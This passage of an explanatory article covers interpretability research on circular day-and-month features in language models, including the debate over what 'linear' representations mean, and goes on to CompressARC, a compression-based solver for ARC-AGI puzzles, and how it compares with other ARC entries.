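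Points spread around a circle pass both tests. If the horizontal position is 1, the vertical position must be 0, and if the horizontal position is 0, the vertical position must be 1 or −1. Each coordinate therefore carries information about the other, however the axes are rotated. The points also don't cluster along any one line, as they would if part of the feature were one-dimensional.

Real data are noisy, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is

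S(f) = the smallest value of I(a; b) over all rotations

where a and b are the two parts and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

### How the circles came to light

The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for such features. An SAE rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active elements, so each element tends to stand for something specific.

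A single element has only one direction, so it cannot cover a circle. The SAE has to use several elements in the same plane, which either point in similar directions or tend to be active on the same words. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar elements into clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the hidden states from its elements alone, which removed everything else the model was representing, and plotted the result along its main axes.

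In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they sorted about 25,000 elements into 1,000 clusters and looked through about half of them. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found circles of days and months. On these circles, words for the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January.

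They found few others and say they do not know why. They may have failed to recognise some features, since eight GPT-2 clusters scored higher than the weekdays on a combination of the two indices. Their plots may also have missed features with more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or such features may be rare.

Their theory gives one reason to expect rarity. A hidden state can hold far more features than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular. With d dimensions and a permitted overlap of δ, there is room for at least exp(Cdδ²) one-dimensional features, where C is a constant. If each feature takes up to k dimensions, the guaranteed number falls to about

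(1/k) × exp(Cdδ²/k²)

For two-dimensional features the exponent is a quarter as large, so it would make sense for a model to use a second dimension only where one is not enough. But these are minimum numbers, and the maximum that the researchers could prove is much higher, so using a second dimension may actually reduce the number only slightly.

### Whether the models use them

A circle is a convenient way to do calendar arithmetic. If Monday is 0 and Friday is 4, four days after Friday is day 8, which wraps around to day 1, Tuesday. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees and the wrapping happens by itself. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and checked the next word:

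| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circular features but cannot use them for this task. Finding that a model represents something therefore doesn't show that the model computes with it.

To test for use, the researchers changed the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (a model from Meta) were running. They fitted a linear map from the five main dimensions of the hidden state at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle:

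circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. They then replaced Monday's point with, say, Thursday's and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the prompts. If the circle is what counts, "two days from Monday" should now produce "Saturday". In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about Thursday. In further tests on Mistral, they moved the point to places where no real day lies, and found that the answer depended on its angle.

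The circle in these experiments came from a map trained to find one, so the researchers repeated the weekday test on Mistral with the plane that the SAE clusters had revealed in layer 8, which they had chosen without using the weekday prompts. With that plane, the model scored the new answer 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 higher with the trained map. When they applied both to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a margin of 2.32, while the trained map had almost no effect. This is evidence that the circle was not just a product of the training.

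How the models add the days is less clear. Engels and colleagues subtracted everything in a late layer of Mistral that the starting day and the number of days could each explain. The remainder formed a clean circle of answers. The researchers suggest that the model may use trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do, but they did not trace the calculation.

### "Non-linear" or "multi-dimensional"

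Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic objected to the original title in July 2024. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separates two claims that researchers had been calling "linear". One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that the model combines them by addition and a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. Olah admits that his team's earlier definition had mixed up the two.

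A circle contradicts only the first claim. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, because researchers would have to rethink what weights mean if features did not add and scale. He thinks most interpretability methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features. The evidence in Engels and colleagues' paper fits the second claim well. Their formula describes a hidden state as a sum of features, and the circles in GPT-2 are slices of a cone, on which the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity.

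Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They titled the final version, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In it, they describe the work as a refinement of the "one-dimensional linear representation hypothesis" and leave open whether models use any representations that have to be non-linear. The new title is more accurate and makes the finding sound less radical.

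Olah also objected that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so seven points on a circle might just be seven separate features. He suggested that continuity would be evidence against this, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. The final version of the paper includes a similar test, which found that in Mistral, "very early" on a given day lies closer to the day before and "very late" lies closer to the day after. This supports treating the circle as one feature, but the test covers only one model and one circle.

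According to the web page *feature manifolds*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) extend the idea by treating features in general as manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces within the hidden state. They recover the weekday circle and add new cases, such as the names of colours. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, challenges a different paper on the shapes that concepts form by showing that random inputs give similar results. This criticism does not concern the circles, but it shows why a striking plot needs support from interventions like those on Mistral and Llama.

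Researchers are still working out what "linear" means, too. In 2026, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divided the hypothesis differently, into the claim that models store features linearly and the claim that a linear function can read them back out. The distinction affects how many features a model can hold. If only k of m possible features are active at once and any method of reading them is allowed, it is enough for the number of neurons to be proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons a model needs when the reading must also be linear. In 2024, Olah had considered making linear readability part of the definition, but was unsure how to formalise it.

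### Verifiable programs as a safety aim

The long-term aim of both papers is to extract programs from AI systems and prove that they behave correctly. Michaud and colleagues name "provably safe AI systems" as the ultimate goal of their work. In the journal version, they add that many AI researchers and business leaders have warned that the race towards more powerful AI could end badly for humanity, and argue that without formal proof nobody can be certain a model does what its developers intended. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as a step towards the same goal, because a program extracted from a language model would need the right variables.

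Neither paper gets close to this for a language model. MIPS produces complete programs, but only from tiny RNNs, and the MIPS paper calls it a proof of principle. The circles come from real language models, but each represents only one variable, not the program that uses it. The proof for the binary adder covers only the Python code, so the network could still make a mistake on an untested input. To benefit from the proof, people would have to run the code instead of the network. They would also need an exact definition of correct behaviour, which most uses of language models lack.

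These are jointly written statements, and they follow a programme that Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set out in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which both papers cite. They do not establish what Liao himself thinks about the dangers of AI, and his résumé describes his part in the research in purely technical terms.

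## Solving puzzles without pretraining: CompressARC and current research

At Carnegie Mellon, Liao returned to the idea behind his 2021 image project, that a system must learn something about data to compress it well. CompressARC applies this idea to puzzles that people can solve from a few examples. He and Gu published it as a blog post in March 2025 and as a paper that December.

### The puzzles

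François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by an input whose output the solver must work out. The same hidden rule turns input into output in every pair. In one puzzle, a green line must grow until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, a grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and the median puzzle has three example pairs. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid's shape and every cell are right.

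Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, but the rules draw on common ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The 400 public training puzzles illustrate these ideas, and the 400 public evaluation puzzles are harder. An average person solves 76.2% of the training puzzles. CompressARC starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone.

### The shortest program that prints the puzzle

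Liao and Gu start from code golf, a game in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. In their version, the program receives no input and must print all the puzzles, but it may put anything in the missing grids. They expect the shortest such program to fill those grids correctly.

Suppose the rule is to move every object one cell to the right. A program that lists every cell of every grid would be long. A shorter program lists only the inputs and includes an instruction to shift the objects. That instruction also produces the missing output without lengthening the program, while any other answer needs an exception, which adds length. The method fails if a wrong rule that fits the examples is shorter than the correct one.

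Searching through all possible programs is infeasible, so Liao and Gu use a fixed program template with blanks to fill in. For each puzzle, the template generates random numbers, z, and a neural network converts them into colour probabilities for every cell. The template then picks each cell's colour at random using those probabilities. The blanks hold the network's weights and two seeds, which are numbers that control the random choices. The first seed selects a useful z. The second makes the chosen colours match the known grids exactly, and it can be shorter if the network predicts those grids better.

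Finding the seeds by trial and error would take exponentially long, as in the 2021 project. CompressARC therefore skips the search and minimises the expected lengths of the seeds:

loss = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures the information in z, where μ and Σ are the means and spreads of the distribution from which z is drawn. The second adds up −log p over all known cells, leaving out the missing grid, where p is the probability the network gave the correct colour. With four possible colours, an even guess adds 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits for a 10 × 10 grid. If the network gives every correct colour a probability of 99%, the whole grid adds only about 1.5 bits.

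This is the loss of a VAE, with one change. Liao and Gu explain in their blog post that, in practice, they give errors in the known grids ten times their normal weight. This pushes the network to reproduce those grids exactly, but training then no longer minimises the length of a program.

### Two thousand steps on one puzzle

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw z from the current distribution N(μ, Σ).
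2. Run the network to get colour probabilities for every grid, including the missing one.
3. Compute the loss from the known grids and the information in z.
4. Use Adam to adjust μ, Σ and the network's weights.

CompressARC collects possible answers as it works on a puzzle. It effectively ignores the first 150 steps, gives uncertain answers less weight, and submits the two grids that come up most often.

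Within about 20 training steps, z holds enough information to reproduce the known grids. The remaining steps reduce that information. Liao and Gu explain how this happens with what they call a mental model, in which z stores the position of a line twice, once for the input grid and once for the output grid, although the line never moves. The KL penalty favours adding noise to both copies. As the second copy becomes less reliable, the network's weights adapt to compute the position from the first. Eventually the second copy is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. The process stops when no remaining piece of information can be derived from the others.

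The network's design also keeps the description short. The network is equivariant, which means that swapping two colours in z swaps the same two colours in the output, and the same holds for rotations, reflections and the order of the example pairs. It therefore treats all colours and directions alike by default, and z must carry extra information for a puzzle that gives red a special role. Equivariance also helps with the missing answer, because the pair that contains it goes through the same operations as the known pairs.

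The network stores its data in 18 tables, and Liao and Gu call the full set a multitensor. Each table covers a different combination of examples, colours, directions, rows and columns. For example, a table of colours and directions can record that red goes with "up" without referring to any cell. Fixed operations average tables, copy information between them, sharpen uncertain choices, shift grids by one cell or take a running maximum in one of eight directions. In simplified form, a running maximum turns the row 0 0 1 0 0 into 0 0 1 1 1, which draws a line from a dot to the edge. Most of the network's 76,000 weights only control what goes into these operations and what happens to the results.

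### Color the Boxes

The main worked example in the paper is a training puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes". Light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. In the output, the corner boxes stay black and the middle one turns magenta. The top box becomes red, the bottom one blue, the right one green and the left one yellow. The network's attempts at the missing grid develop as follows:

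| Step | The answer at this stage |
|---|---|
| 50 | The light blue lines are in place, and the other cells have no clear colours |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells tend to have similar colours |
| 200 | Larger patches of colour stop at the light blue lines |
| 350 | The side boxes have the right colours, but the edges are untidy and the middle is uncertain |
| 1500 | The answer is correct apart from occasional mistakes, which the vote removes |

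At the end of training, only four of the 18 tables in z still hold information. One gives the rows of the light blue lines in each example, and another gives the columns. A third matches four colours with four directions, in reverse, so its entry for "up" is the blue of the bottom box. The last identifies magenta and light blue, the colours of the middle box and the lines. Together, the four tables are close to what a person would write to explain the puzzle.

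Liao and Gu point out that this was a good run. The table of colours and directions nearly lost its information before recovering around step 200, about when the correct colours appeared. In some repeat runs, one of the four tables lost all its information, and CompressARC usually failed to find the answer afterwards.

Even a readable z does not explain the whole solution. In another puzzle, the task is to fill the smallest rectangle around a red shape with light blue. CompressARC finds the answer within 150 steps, and two of the surviving tables record roughly how many light blue cells each row and column has. Liao and Gu say it is unclear how the network determines the rectangle's borders. To find out, someone would have to interpret the weights, as Liao tried to do for other networks at MIT.

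### Results and fair comparisons

CompressARC solved 34.75% of the training puzzles and 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, and the evaluation set took 138 hours. Longer training would probably not have helped much, since the evaluation score was already 20.75% after 1,250 steps and peaked at 21.5% after 1,500. Choosing among candidate answers is a bigger limitation, because the score would have been 33.75% with 1,000 guesses instead of two.

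Liao and Gu compare CompressARC with several other methods, but the scores come from three different sets of puzzles:

| Method | Training data | Score | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | The target puzzle | 0.75% | Public |
| CompressARC | The target puzzle | 20% | Public |
| HRM, reduced version | Test puzzles | 31% | Public |
| HRM | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% | Public |
| Brute-force rule search | None | 40% | Private |
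| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private |

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is another network trained only on ARC puzzles. Its scores and the U-Net's can be compared directly with CompressARC's. The scores for brute-force search and o3 are not directly comparable, although Liao and Gu say that the public and semi-private sets are equally difficult.

The U-Net, a standard image network, trained under the same restriction as CompressARC. Its score shows how hard it is to learn from one puzzle, but the comparison is uneven because the U-Net could not attempt puzzles whose inputs and outputs differ in shape and scored zero on them. It also lacked the KL penalty and the specialised layers, so the gap in scores doesn't show which matters more. Running CompressARC's own network without the penalty would be a better test.

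The brute-force result is also a useful comparison for the 20%, because that method tries out hand-written rules and uses neither training data nor a neural network. Liao and Gu write that, with so little data to learn from, they would not normally expect a method to solve a single puzzle. That expectation is reasonable for neural networks but not for every method, since a person who knows what ARC rules tend to look like can build much of that knowledge into a solver.

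### How much the designers contributed

CompressARC never trains on the training puzzles. Liao and Gu write that they used them only to help engineer better layers. They list abilities such as filling in patterns, cropping, joining dots with lines and moving things a short way, and believe that particular layers provide each one. The system cannot count, rotate or enlarge shapes, plan, or extend a pattern over a long distance.

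Some of the built-in knowledge is specific to these puzzles. The network handles black separately because it is usually the background, and leaves out colours that do not appear in the puzzle. Before training starts, CompressARC uses a few rules to check whether outputs always have the same shape as their inputs or as one another. If so, it fixes the shape of the answer in advance.

Liao and Gu defend this engineering by appealing to description length. A program that prints the whole dataset contains the design only once but needs new seeds for every puzzle, so a long design can make the whole program shorter if it shortens the seeds enough. The argument is sound, but they don't measure the length of the design, so we can't tell whether it does make the program shorter. We also can't tell how closely the design fits the training set from the lower score on the evaluation puzzles, because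 those puzzles are also harder.

### The weights are free

A more serious omission is that CompressARC's loss does not count the network's weights, even though its template needs a separate set of 76,000 for every puzzle. MDL counts the bits needed to describe the model as well as the data that the model leaves unexplained, as Yang, Shi and colleagues explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026).

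At 32 bits each, those weights take up about 2.4 million bits. Writing out a puzzle with seven known grids of the maximum size, cell by cell, takes only about 21,000 bits. Counted this way, CompressARC's program is much longer than a plain list of the puzzle's contents, and it would still be longer at one bit per weight.

A partial answer is that if every weight takes the same number of bits whatever its value, the total is constant and does not affect which solution is shortest. But information can then move from z, where it adds to the length, into the weights, where it does not. Liao and Gu believe this happened in the rectangle puzzle. Between steps 600 and 1,000, one table lost most of its information while the answer stayed the same, probably because the network had memorised it.

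The derivation in their blog post includes a term for the weights, which would penalise large ones. They write of this term, "We don't use it. Maybe it matters, but we don't know", and call the omission "somewhat reckless". They suggest compressing all the puzzles together with one shared set of weights, which would leave less room to memorise any single puzzle. In one version, a simple hypernetwork would convert a short list of numbers for each puzzle into weights. They did not try this because it would have slowed down their research.

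The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the blog post's, which is that lossless compression is sufficient for intelligent behaviour. They show that a network with the right symmetries and layers can often generalise from one puzzle when training limits the information in its input. Whether shorter programs in the full sense would give better answers is still untested. Yang and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether simplicity explains generalisation in networks with far more weights than data. Their own experiments support a link, since their estimate of a network's description length closely tracked how much worse it did on new images in two collections of small photographs.

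### Other small solvers

A later model gives some support to the idea of sharing weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on all the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned list of numbers, much as Liao and Gu had proposed. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation set after an hour and a half on one high-end consumer graphics card, which made it more accurate and far faster than CompressARC. Sharing weights may not account for the whole gain, because the two designs differ in many other ways.

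Nicky Case and Nora Danger also search for short descriptions, but without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their system, which uses an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, to find programs that best compress a puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, and needed about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. They title one section "Compression Is Not All You Need" and add preferences based on language and perception. Like CompressARC, their system combines compression with knowledge supplied by people.

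CompressARC solves only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize (2025), compared with 7% for Vakde's model. Chollet and colleagues tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on ordinary people, and at least two people solved each one.

### ARC-AGI in late 2026

The best scores are now far higher. In the 2026 competition, four teams exceeded 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, while the previous year's winning score was 24.03%. Chen's result won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

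Many of these systems are much larger than CompressARC. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its language model has 176 billion parameters, over two million times as many as CompressARC, and runs as a team of agents that write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices. Models trained from scratch have also improved. According to Faisal, one with 76 million parameters, a thousand times as many as CompressARC, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

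ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces still grids with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. CompressARC could not play these games in its present form, because it needs the whole puzzle before training begins.

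CompressARC's score is not competitive. It is interesting mainly because it uses so little data, and ARC-AGI-1 is still a useful test of data efficiency. Vakde makes the same point about the benchmark, setting aside language models and methods that rely on large amounts of synthetic data or human design.

### Compression as a route to general intelligence

The case for compression goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that uses every program able to produce the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it, but in theory it works for any prediction task and is equivalent to the best possible compressor. Liao and Gu see CompressARC as a practical approximation of it. They conclude that combining deep learning with MDL could offer an alternative route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that complements pretraining. They also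 suggest trying this approach where data are scarce, as in drug discovery and protein design.

ARC Prize, which organised the competition, awarded the CompressARC paper third place and $5,000 from a field of 90 submissions. Chollet and colleagues call its generalisation "remarkable" for such a small network. They present it as an example of a "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve its solution to one task, and they consider such loops the main theme of that year's progress. Their summary says CompressARC's VAE loss includes "decoder regularization", but Liao and Gu left out that term, which accounts for the network's weights.

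Liao's résumé lists CompressARC as his research in Gu's group. It also lists the talks in Gwangju and at NVIDIA and a submission to the NeurIPS conference. Its latest entry is the December 2025 award.

The paper lists several unfinished improvements besides shared weights. One is to stop important tables from losing all their information early in training. Liao and Gu tried setting a minimum amount of information but never saw a table recover, and they now suggest starting with a high minimum and lowering it gradually. Another is a layer that copies a shape to several places, which many ARC puzzles require. Their best attempt worked on toy puzzles but not well enough on real ones. They consider the layer less relevant to AGI because it would mainly add another ability designed for ARC.
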